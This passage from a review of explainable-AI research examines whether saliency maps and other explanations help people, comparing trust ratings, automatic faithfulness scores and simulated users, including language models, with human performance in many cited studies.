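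Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the diagnosis and 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). It rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They saw the same photographs in both phases, so part of the gain could again come from seeing them a second time. Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists' gaze came to rest more often when they disagreed with the model and when the lesion was complex, which the team interprets as greater mental effort.

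Judging by the p-values, the 2024 gain of 0.9 points and the 2025 gain of 2.8 points each have a margin of error of about two points. A true gain of one or two points would fit both results, so the studies conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 result is better described as a gain too small for the study to detect than as proof that explanations leave accuracy unchanged.

### Useful, empty and absent explanations

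Ratings can also stay the same when performance differs. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with a chess lesson for online workers. The explanations were sentences the researchers wrote themselves, not heatmaps. Workers practised on up to ten puzzles, and after a mistake, a computer assistant recommended the best move. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third received a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then tried five new puzzles without help.

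The researchers scored each puzzle by the number of moves and the time a worker needed:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

The shortest solution took two moves, so a worker who found it in 30 seconds scored 0.129. The average scores were as follows:

| | No explanation | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

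On the test, the group with useful explanations did significantly better than the group with empty ones (p = 0.024). For someone who needs only two moves, the difference is equivalent to taking 30 seconds instead of 48. The questionnaires alone would not have revealed this benefit, because the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504) or the assistant (p = 0.851), or in how well they thought the assistant explained things (p = 0.213). The average rating for how well it explained things was slightly lower in the group with useful explanations.

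Shymanski and colleagues expected even empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanations, but they did not. Useful explanations also did not significantly improve test performance compared with no explanations. The researchers suspect the messages annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared.

The difference in scores is also less certain than its p-value alone would imply. The researchers dropped puzzles that were unfinished, had more than ten mistakes or took more than five minutes, which left 208 of the 371 test attempts. If one kind of explanation made people more likely to give up, this filter would have hidden that effect. The survey groups had only 29 to 35 people each, so the survey could have missed modest differences in satisfaction.

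### New methods that rest on ratings

Researchers who propose new ways of making saliency maps still often use ratings as their only evidence from people. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used plain gradient maps throughout and varied how they trained the network. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. In a third version, they added a step that smooths the patterns inside the network.

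Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 maps on a five-point scale for two statements, one about whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and the other "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." They also compared the three kinds of map side by side and chose the most comprehensible. The last two rows of the table show each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from the study's two collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and FMNIST (pictures of clothing).

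| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, FMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |

The students put the least trust in the network that was right most often. They did not know which network had produced each map, and they described the maps from ordinary training as noisy. They liked the smoothed maps partly because these matched the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures altered to cause errors from 4.8% to 54.3%, so someone who expects such attacks has good reason to trust a network trained this way, even if it is less accurate on unaltered pictures. But the students were asked about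 trust in general, and even the highest average rating, 3.14, was close to neutral. The ratings support Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion that people perceive the smoothed maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but the students did no task that would show whether the maps helped them.

In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) used people's preferences to evaluate saliency maps. Their method divides a picture along boundaries of colour and shape and calculates how much each region contributes to the model's answer. Twenty people each saw four photographs, with four maps for each, and ranked the maps by how helpful they seemed for understanding the answer. The new method came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10%, and a version that splits the picture into rectangles in 6%.

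The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but it may have little to do with the model. A map that follows the outline of an object looks neat whether or not the network relied on the whole object, and neat maps may have misled some workers in *HIVE*. Rashid and colleagues describe their measure as perceived usefulness, yet they conclude that people "actually find" the new explanations most useful. They could have tested usefulness by asking people to predict the model's answers with each kind of map.

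### When trust doesn't rise, and when confidence is justified

Explanations don't always raise trust or satisfaction. Newen and colleagues gave 96 people only accuracy figures for two classifiers of handwritten digits, and gave another 100 the same figures with a visual explanation. The explanation was a picture of a whole dataset that marked where a classifier was uncertain, not a saliency map. Neither satisfaction (p = 0.248) nor trust (p = 0.933) differed significantly between the groups. The group with the picture reported slightly more mistrust, and Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, although its p-value was 0.070.

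Participants in that study still adjusted their trust to evidence. They all first compared two classifiers by accuracy figures alone, and they placed more trust in the one that did better on new data. In Jin and colleagues' study, neurosurgeons' trust likewise rose with the model's test results but not with its maps.

In several studies of saliency maps, ratings of trust or confidence did not match performance. People who saw maps in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment made slightly better predictions but were no more confident, and Kares and colleagues found equal trust in maps that differed in usefulness. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study trusted AI less after its feedback had made them more accurate. In the black-border experiment, the people who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, although they performed at chance.

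The evidence supports the claim that ratings of trust, confidence or satisfaction can't replace a test of performance, because they can rise, fall or stay the same whatever happens to accuracy. The broader claim that heatmaps generally raise confidence without raising accuracy is too strong. The study that fits it best used more than heatmaps, and its successor found a gain in accuracy.

Extra confidence can also be justified when accuracy stays the same. If people state their confidence as a probability, researchers can calculate

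$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average stated confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose that doctors are right 73% of the time with or without maps. If the maps raise their average confidence from 60% to 70%, the doctors were underconfident before and now judge themselves more accurately. If confidence instead rises from 73% to 83%, the maps have made them overconfident. Doctors whose average confidence matches their accuracy may still be just as sure of their wrong diagnoses as of their right ones, much like the workers who judged the networks trained on captioned pictures. Maps that helped people recognize their own mistakes would raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, but an average over all answers can't show this.

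## Automatic scores and simulated users as substitutes for people

Experiments that measure people's performance are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. Some calculate a score from the saliency map and the classifier, and others replace the participant with a computer program. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted formal scores on the condition that they track performance in real settings, and several teams have checked whether they do.

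### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

*RISE* (2018) proposed two scores that researchers now use widely. Deletion measures how fast the class probability falls as software removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the map marks as most important. If $p(r)$ is the probability after a share $r$ of the pixels has gone, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

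A low score is good because it means the classifier relied on the highlighted pixels. Insertion works in reverse, starting from an empty or blurred picture and adding the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "cat", and two maps rank its pixels differently. The invented figures below show the probability as more pixels turn black:

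| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The area of the strip between two neighbouring points is roughly their average times 0.25. For map A, the first strip is 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, and all four strips add up to about 0.23. Map B scores 0.51, so map A is better by this measure.

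The pointing game compares the map with a box that people drew around the object. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box. A variant called the energy pointing game uses the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside. *RISE* objects to comparisons with regions drawn by people because such comparisons can't establish whether a map marks the true cause of the model's answer. A faithful map of the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow would highlight the snow, which is outside the box around the wolf, and so would score a miss.

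Deletion and insertion avoid this problem, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study with breast MRI scans, reports that their results depend on how large the removed patches are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the correct one. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that different faithfulness scores often rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperformed leading methods on existing scores.

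Even a reliable deletion score wouldn't measure how the map looks. It depends only on the order of the pixels, so a designer could make the whole map fainter or turn most of it nearly black without changing the score, though a person would notice the difference.

### Scores compared with people's performance

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and calculated seven automatic scores for the maps they showed participants. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. About half had no experience with saliency maps, and all had to pass a short quiz on how to read them.

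The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, and the team picked 12 of its classes at random. For each class, participants looked at three pictures with their maps and estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class. They then judged which of six more pictures it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction. Before the study, the team predicted that participants' ratings and performance would both be best with Guided Backpropagation.

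| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements of single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Energy pointing game (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

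The Grad-CAM group estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups. On single pictures, its lead was significant only over the LIME group. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, including deletion and the energy pointing game. Grad-CAM did better on insertion, although insertion and deletion are both supposed to measure faithfulness.

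Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the maps were displayed. The team laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, while the LIME maps showed the photograph only faintly and the Guided Backpropagation maps didn't show it at all. All participants could see the original photograph above the map, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match up the two images themselves.

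The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates of 37% to 40% as only slightly better than chance, but even that may be too generous. ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's pictures, so if the test pictures were typical, someone who answered "correct" every time would have made fewer mistakes than any of the groups.

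The team also examined whether people in each group judged a class more accurately when its maps had better scores. It ran 21 analyses, one for each score in each group. Twelve gave a significant result, and in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. In the LIME group, for example, people made larger errors on classes whose maps scored well on insertion. In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, people did better with maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, which researchers normally count as a defect.

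Only the deletion and energy pointing game scores were related to people's accuracy in the expected direction in all three groups, though not always significantly. In the Guided Backpropagation group, a deletion score 0.1 better was associated with estimates about 4 points closer to the truth. In the Grad-CAM group, the same improvement was associated with estimates only 0.2 points closer, which was not significant.

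All these relationships come from only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes. If the classifier is very confident about a class, that class may have unusual deletion and insertion scores and also be easier or harder for people to judge, regardless of its saliency maps. The results are good evidence against using the scores in place of people, but weak evidence that deletion is a better guide than insertion.

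Earlier comparisons had found similar mismatches. Nguyen and colleagues found that scores based on boxes around objects did not indicate how well people judged the classifier's labels, and Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness scores did not indicate which maps were useful. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) used methods from psychophysics, the study of how people respond to controlled stimuli. They found that automatic scores did not rank the explanation methods consistently or reflect how useful an explanation was to people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reaches the same conclusion.

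Comparisons between real attribution methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the maps also look different. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled correctness directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, giving 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The task was artificial and used time series (measurements over time), and neither prior knowledge nor visual intuition could help. Not every difference in correctness led to a difference in how well people understood the model. A small lead on a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users, even if the score is accurate.

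The same problem affects counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to an input would change the model's output. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares seven automatic scores with people's ratings on several datasets. People tended to be less satisfied with more diverse explanations on one dataset and more satisfied with them on another.

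### Training a model to do the participant's task

The deletion score is calculated the same way whether the user wants to predict a label or find a fault. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) instead proposed SimEvals, a method for testing explanations on a particular task. It trains a machine-learning model, called the agent, to answer the questions that participants would face.

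The researcher generates many examples of what a participant would see, such as an image with its saliency map, and pairs each with the right answer. The simulated user learns from some of these examples, and the researcher measures its accuracy on the rest. The researcher then repeats the procedure with other explanations and with none. If the simulated user can't learn the task from one kind of explanation, that explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and there is little point in recruiting people to try it.

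Chen and colleagues compared agents with online workers on two tasks that used numbers instead of pictures. In the furniture task, workers had to say whether making an item longer would raise the price a model predicted for it. In the income task, they had to detect whether a model that predicted income had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced missing ages. There were three kinds of explanation, with 20 workers for each. LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, gave each feature an importance score. The third was a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to show each feature's contribution directly.

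| Accuracy | Furniture, agent | Furniture, people | Income, agent | Income, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the explanations that clearly helped the agent also helped people. LIME was the best method for the furniture task and the worst for the income task, so a researcher who used one ranking for both tasks would have chosen badly for one of them.

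People still did far worse than the agents. With SHAP, the agent found every income fault, while people found about two-thirds of the right answers. With LIME on the same task, the agent scored 76% and people did no better than guessing. An agent's success shows that the explanations contain the information, but not that people can extract it. Similarly, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' small network extracted more information from Grad-CAM maps than people did.

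In a third comparison, the agent predicted a model's output best with LIME, as Hase and Bansal's participants had, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because the tests differed. Hase and Bansal withheld explanations during the test, while the agent saw one for every test case, including LIME's own estimate of the model's output. Without that estimate and the other totals LIME supplied, the agent's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%, compared with 88.7% for an agent without any explanation.

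Researchers can also use SimEvals to estimate how many examples people need to see. In the income task, the agent with SHAP scored 63% when it had one case from each model, 84% with ten, and 99.8% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore showed workers plots that combined 1,000 cases. The designer of a debugging study could use a similar trial run to check whether a handful of heatmaps is enough to reveal a fault.

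The team applied the method to saliency maps by repeating part of Adebayo and colleagues' study of faulty dog classifiers, using a classifier that had learned from random labels. An agent that saw the picture and the classifier's answer detected the fault with more than 95% accuracy. An agent that saw the picture and a map but not the answer reached only 50% to 65%, even after the team tried different agent designs. This fits the behaviour of Adebayo and colleagues' participants, who had also relied on the classifier's answers.

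Chen and colleagues could not recreate the background fault, for which the maps were more useful, because the original code was unavailable. The agent's low score also doesn't prove that the maps contained no clue. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people learn better than machines from some kinds of data, and the agent may have been bad at reading heatmaps. A researcher could check this by first giving the agent maps with an obvious sign of the fault. If it missed that too, its failure on the real maps would be only weak evidence that they contained no clue.

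### Language models as participants

A language model can follow written instructions and learn from a few examples in its prompt, so researchers do not have to train a new agent for each task. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations were lists of words that stood for the concepts a classifier used, rather than heatmaps.

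The procedure, like Colin and colleagues', had a teaching phase followed by a test. The language model was given a description of the task, usually with examples of the classifier's answers, and in some conditions also explanations. It then predicted the classifier's answers for new texts, which came without explanations. Running GPT-4o-mini on 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, explanations and other settings cost about $7, while Colin and colleagues paid their participants about $1,600.

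GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 all did best with concepts from non-negative factorization, the technique behind *CRAFT*. But the researchers concede that they have no proof human participants would produce the same ranking.

The explanations also made no detectable difference when the language model was given the real class names. The team suspected that the model was solving the task without using the explanations, so they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", whose meanings the model had to infer. The explanations then clearly improved its predictions.

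Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that neither version of the test can be trusted without further checks. They repeated the experiment with newer language models and added two more kinds of explanation: written justifications and importance scores for each word, the text equivalent of a saliency map.

With real class names, some language models scored above 70% on several datasets when they had only the task description and the names, with no examples or explanations. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

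$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 70\%$$

The language models and the classifiers apparently made mistakes on some of the same texts. Human participants may not make those mistakes, which would give simulated users an initial advantage over real users.

Adding explanations changed the predictions only a little. Concepts and word scores slightly but significantly improved them with the main language model, but the pattern was reversed with Llama-3.1-8B. The content of the explanations often seemed not to matter. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

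Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The team invented an explanation that gives only the class's real name as a concept, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It reveals what the label stands for but nothing about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method. Withholding explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, because the language model learns what the labels mean from the explanations during teaching.

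The researchers leave open whether the language models sometimes used the explanations. The gains were larger where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The language models tested had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. The researchers recommend using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, several language models, and a comparison with an explanation that only leaks the labels.

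### Screening and certifying

A good result on any of these substitutes does not guarantee that a map helps people. Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of Kares and colleagues' measures but did not help people most. Agents reached 100% with explanations that left many people guessing, and an explanation with no information about the classifier ranked first in tests with language models.

SimEvals is the best suited to screening out bad explanations, because it tests whether a display contains the information that a particular task requires. It can also reject a good display because the agent is weak, so a rejection deserves weight when the agent has already learned the same task from a display known to contain the answer. Deletion can reveal a narrower defect. If removing the highlighted pixels lowers the class probability no faster than removing random ones, there is reason to doubt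 that the map reflects the model. If two maps both pass this test, a difference in their scores is a poor reason to prefer one of them.

Language models are currently less suitable for screening. A low score may mean only that the simulator ignored the explanation. Neither of the two studies compared its simulators with people or tested image heatmaps. A researcher with a new heatmap method could use a trained agent to drop the versions that carry no information for the task, then test the rest on people, including a group that sees no maps.

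## Psychological accounts of how people read heatmaps

Automatic scores and simulated users can indicate whether a heatmap contains useful information, but not how people interpret it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why heatmaps help people in some experiments but not in others, and these explanations vary in how well the results support them.

### Where the model looked and what it found there

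A heatmap marks a place in the picture without showing which property of that place affected the score. Two similar classes can therefore have almost the same map. Suppose a network has two channels that matter for husky and malamute, two breeds of sled dog. One responds to dogs' faces in general, with a weight of 0.8 for "husky" and 0.7 for "malamute". The other responds to blue eyes, with weights of 0.3 and −0.2. In a photograph of a blue-eyed dog, the face channel has a value of 5 at both the muzzle and the eyes, and the blue-eye channel has a value of 2 at the eyes. Grad-CAM then gives these values:

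| | Map for "husky" | Map for "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Eyes | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |

Both maps show a bright face on a dark background, so a viewer couldn't tell from either one that blue eyes are evidence for one breed and against the other.

In Müller's view, maps help when a person can infer what the model used from which part of the image the map highlights. A person can do this when the map highlights snow under a wolf, but not when it highlights the ears of two similar foxes. She suggests that maps failed in Chu and colleagues' age-guessing experiment because people already knew where to look on a face but couldn't work out an age from the wrinkles. In Puri and colleagues' study of experienced chess players, one type of saliency map helped players choose their moves. A player who knows how the pieces move may only need to know which ones matter. Two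 other types of map made the players worse because they highlighted too many positions or too few.

Telling people what a highlighted region represents, as well as where it is, usually helps, though the fox task in *CRAFT* is an exception. Müller found that maps combined with information about concepts did better than ordinary maps in every study she reviewed that compared the two, but she notes that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method.

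The explanation is also hard to refute. Müller had to infer from each study's description what its task demanded of people, and she acknowledges that these judgements could be wrong. Once a study has found that heatmaps didn't help, it is easy to decide that its task must have required knowing "what". A stricter test would classify the tasks before anyone knew the results.

### Comparing the map with one's own

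Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a heatmap by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. Before seeing a map, people expect the model to give the answer they would give. The map then shifts their belief towards the label whose imagined map it resembles most. The theory describes this shift with Bayes' rule:

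$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $e$ is the heatmap, and $P(c \mid x)$ is how strongly the person expects the model to answer $c$ before seeing the map. The sum covers all the labels under consideration. The remaining term, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how likely the person would be to give this map as the reason for label $c$. It falls exponentially as the map departs from the person's own:

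$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e_c^P))\big]$$

The map that the person would draw for $c$ is $e_c^P$, and $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch matters. The similarity is 1 if the two maps mark the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. With only two labels, $a$ and $b$, the formulas reduce to

$$\frac{P(a \mid e,x)}{P(b \mid e,x)} = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)}\,\exp\big[\lambda\,(\mathrm{sim}_a - \mathrm{sim}_b)\big]$$

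For example, a viewer might see a photograph of a barn with a weathervane and have to guess whether the classifier labelled it "barn" or "flagpole". The viewer is initially 80% sure that it answered "barn", so the odds are 4 to 1. The heatmap highlights the weathervane. The heatmap's similarity to the map the viewer would draw for "barn" is 0.3, and its similarity to the one for "flagpole" is 0.7. If $\lambda$ is 4, the odds become 4 × exp(−1.6), or about 0.8, and the viewer's belief in "barn" falls to 45%.

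The formula also implies that some maps have almost no effect on people's beliefs. People would probably draw nearly the same map for two similar foxes. The two similarities would then be nearly equal, the exponential would be close to 1, and the odds would barely change. The theory thus makes the problem with "where" and "what" precise, although the experiment did not test this case.

Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 classifier had misclassified. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given. One was the true label, and the other was the classifier's wrong answer or, if it had answered correctly, a class it often confused with the true one. A control group of 41 people saw no heatmaps, and the researchers used their answers as the starting belief for each photograph. Another 46 people saw heatmaps. Separate groups drew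 the maps needed to apply the theory, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives.

Without maps, people predicted the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier chose that label for only about a third of the pictures. With maps, their accuracy rose by about 14 percentage points on pictures the classifier got wrong and fell by about 3 points on pictures it got right. The theory predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of 2. Maps reduced accuracy on 33 of the 89 pictures.

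Across the pictures, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy. This is limited support for the theory because the predictions start from the control group's answers to the same pictures, which might correlate well with the other group's answers on their own. The team also had not planned this analysis in advance. The full theory matched people's answers significantly more closely than the control group's answers alone did (p = 0.006), which is better evidence. It also did better than a version that added up the differences between maps pixel by pixel, but by a smaller margin (p = 0.02).

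The drawings are a weaker part of the evidence. For the true label, people were asked to enclose the object, while for the other label, they enclosed the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to. The team excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels because their outlines differed too much from the average. The "map one would have drawn" is therefore an average of drawings by people who drew alike, none of whom interpreted the heatmaps.

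### Better predictions or more doubt

The same research group had found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, gave 631 people the same kind of choice for about 150 pictures each, two-thirds of them misclassified. People without explanations correctly predicted 85% of the classifier's right answers but only 33% of its wrong ones. For people who saw maps together with helpful example pictures, the figures were 79% and 44%. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, but this gain can't be attributed to the maps alone.

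To isolate the effect of the maps, the team compared all the conditions with maps to all those without. Maps multiplied participants' odds of predicting the classifier's wrong answers by about 1.5 and their odds of predicting its right answers by about 0.6. Applied to the control group's figures, these changes would raise participants' accuracy from 33% to about 43% on wrong answers and lower it from 85% to about 77% on right ones. If the classifier had been right on three-quarters of the pictures, as ResNet-50 typically is on ImageNet, the same changes would have lowered participants' overall accuracy from about 72% to 68%.

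These results may reflect general doubt more than insight. One of the two labels was always the true one, so anything that made people less willing to choose it would improve their predictions where the classifier was wrong and worsen them where it was right. By a rough calculation, maps made people about 10 points less likely to choose the true label where the classifier was wrong and about 8 points less likely where it was right, so they became only slightly more doubtful where it was wrong. In the 2022 experiment, the corresponding drops were 14 and 3 points, which suggests that those participants learned something about individual pictures.

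The 2021 experiment also tested whether people start from their own answers. The more familiar the two categories were, the better participants predicted the classifier's right answers and the worse they predicted its errors. Maps weakened both tendencies. Yang and colleagues interpret this as people projecting their beliefs onto the classifier and maps correcting them. But people who only assume that classifiers are accurate would show the same pattern, since they would also choose the label they believed to be true.

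Müller reports that whether maps helped or harmed also depended on the classifier's correctness in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), by Folke and colleagues. In that study, maps helped more with "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, than with ordinary mistakes. The team behind the 2022 theory, which included several of the same researchers, found no clear difference between the two kinds of error in a pilot study.

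Doctors may also judge a model by whether it agrees with their own diagnosis. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, asked seven radiology residents and a medical student whether they would certify a classifier that diagnosed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) for use on similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases it got right and 25 of the 64 it got wrong. In 16 of those 25 cases, they said they certified it because they agreed with its diagnosis. All the participants saw saliency maps, so the study can't show whether the maps made them more or less careful.

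### Verifying an answer

A heatmap that resembles the reader's own can make the model's answer more believable without showing that it is true. Fok and Weld argue that explanations must let people verify the model's answer, but their 2023 review covers many kinds of explanation and includes only two or three studies of image classification. Müller's findings are more direct evidence about heatmaps. People with maps rarely did better than the model alone, which she considers consistent with Fok and Weld's argument. The argument concerns decisions about the picture, whereas a developer checking whether a classifier relies on snow doesn't need the map to verify that the animal is a wolf.

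Research on visual cueing shows that marking a location can be enough to help people find a target. In these experiments, people search for a target, such as a tumour in a mammogram or a forbidden object in a scanned suitcase, and a system highlights likely locations. According to Müller, correct highlights consistently improve people's performance. This fits the verification argument in cases where people can recognize the target once they look in the right place.

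But people may not check a highlight even when they can. When the system is wrong, they miss targets it hasn't marked and report targets that aren't there. A highlight also doesn't help people check the rest of the picture. In a study of visual quality control by Müller, Reindel and colleagues, people shown misplaced highlights performed worse than people without explanations, and misplaced highlights did more harm than any other kind of AI error.

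Chu and colleagues, by contrast, found that false maps made little difference when people guessed ages. Müller attributes the different result to the task, arguing that a map's quality matters only when people need to know where to look.

In cueing experiments, the highlight is often the model's answer itself, so these experiments don't show what a heatmap adds to that answer. A box around a suspected tumour shows the doctor both that the system has found something and where it is. Müller excluded target-detection studies from her review because they did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI.

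### Effects of the display

People can also misread the importance that a map assigns. Schuff and colleagues (2022) found that a word's length and position in a text heatmap distort how important people think it was to the model, so two words with the same score may seem unequally important.

With image heatmaps, the effects of display have been smaller or have depended on the viewer. Yang and colleagues showed some participants coloured heatmaps and others pictures with the unimportant parts blurred, and found no significant difference. Müller describes a study of bone fractures by Famiglini and colleagues in which the level of detail affected only the more experienced radiologists, who did better with fine-grained maps than with coarse ones. Colour affected only the less experienced radiologists, who did better with ordinary heatmap colours than with red and blue for the presence or absence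 of a fracture.

The kind of picture matters too. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only the parts of a picture that a map marked as most important, and tested how easily they could classify it. The pictures showed single objects, indoor scenes or landscapes. People recognize an object mainly from one area, an indoor scene from how its objects relate, and a landscape from its overall properties.

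Grad-CAM's selections were easy to classify for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects. XRAI, an attribution method that marks connected regions, showed the opposite pattern. People's ratings of the maps matched their performance. In her review, Müller cites this study as evidence that maps are easier to use when a single object defines the class, but its results support this for XRAI and not for Grad-CAM.

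Müller and colleagues also had the classifier label the visible segments. The Grad-CAM and XRAI selections that were easy for people to classify were largely easy for the classifier too, but this did not hold for selections based on people's eye movements or drawings. The areas that people consider important are therefore not a reliable guide to what a network needs, which is a problem for anyone who judges a saliency map by how closely it matches the areas they would choose.

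### Maps for "why this rather than that"

Elisha and colleagues propose that a map should come with the question it answers, and that users should be able to ask why the model chose one class rather than another. To make a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, they replace the score of a single class with the difference between two:

$$s_{A,B} = f_A - f_B$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, each channel's weight becomes its weight for $A$ minus its weight for $B$. The method also keeps negative values, which count in favour of $B$. In the sled dog example, the muzzle now gets 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 and the eyes get 4.6 − 3.1 = 1.5. The evidence that the two breeds share mostly cancels, so the eyes stand out.

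The method handles questions about a whole group of classes, such as "Why a car?", by adding up their scores. A user can then ask why the model predicted "sports car" rather than any other car, or a car rather than a truck.

Elisha and colleagues tested such maps only with automatic scores. One score is the gap between the two classes' probabilities after the highlighted pixels are removed. The best evidence from people comes from *SCOUT*, which used maps of this kind in lessons about birds. It did not test whether the learners could predict a classifier's mistakes.

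A contrastive map still shows only a location. It can direct a viewer to a dog's eyes, but the viewer has to notice that they are blue and guess that the colour matters. The viewer also has to choose the alternative class, and evidence shared by both classes cancels out of the map. Someone who asks "Why husky and not malamute?" may learn about the eyes, but if the classifier relies on snow for both breeds, the map will not show it.

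## Pooled results and the design choices that make studies hard to compare

Individual experiments on saliency maps disagree, so several researchers have tried to combine their results. The largest attempt that deals only with saliency maps is Müller's review of 68 user studies from 52 publications. She searched four databases in February 2024 and followed citations in both directions. The database searches added only 14 of the 52 publications, partly because abstracts often don't mention that people took part in an experiment. She required each study to measure people's performance with maps that a real attribution method had made for a real network. She did not exclude studies for poor methods, because she wanted to cover as many conditions as possible.

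### Counting benefits and costs

In 47 of the 68 studies, Müller found a comparison between maps and a baseline without them. She recorded which outcomes each study reported at least once:

| Outcome | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps helped | 26 | 55.3% |
| Maps made no difference | 33 | 70.2% |
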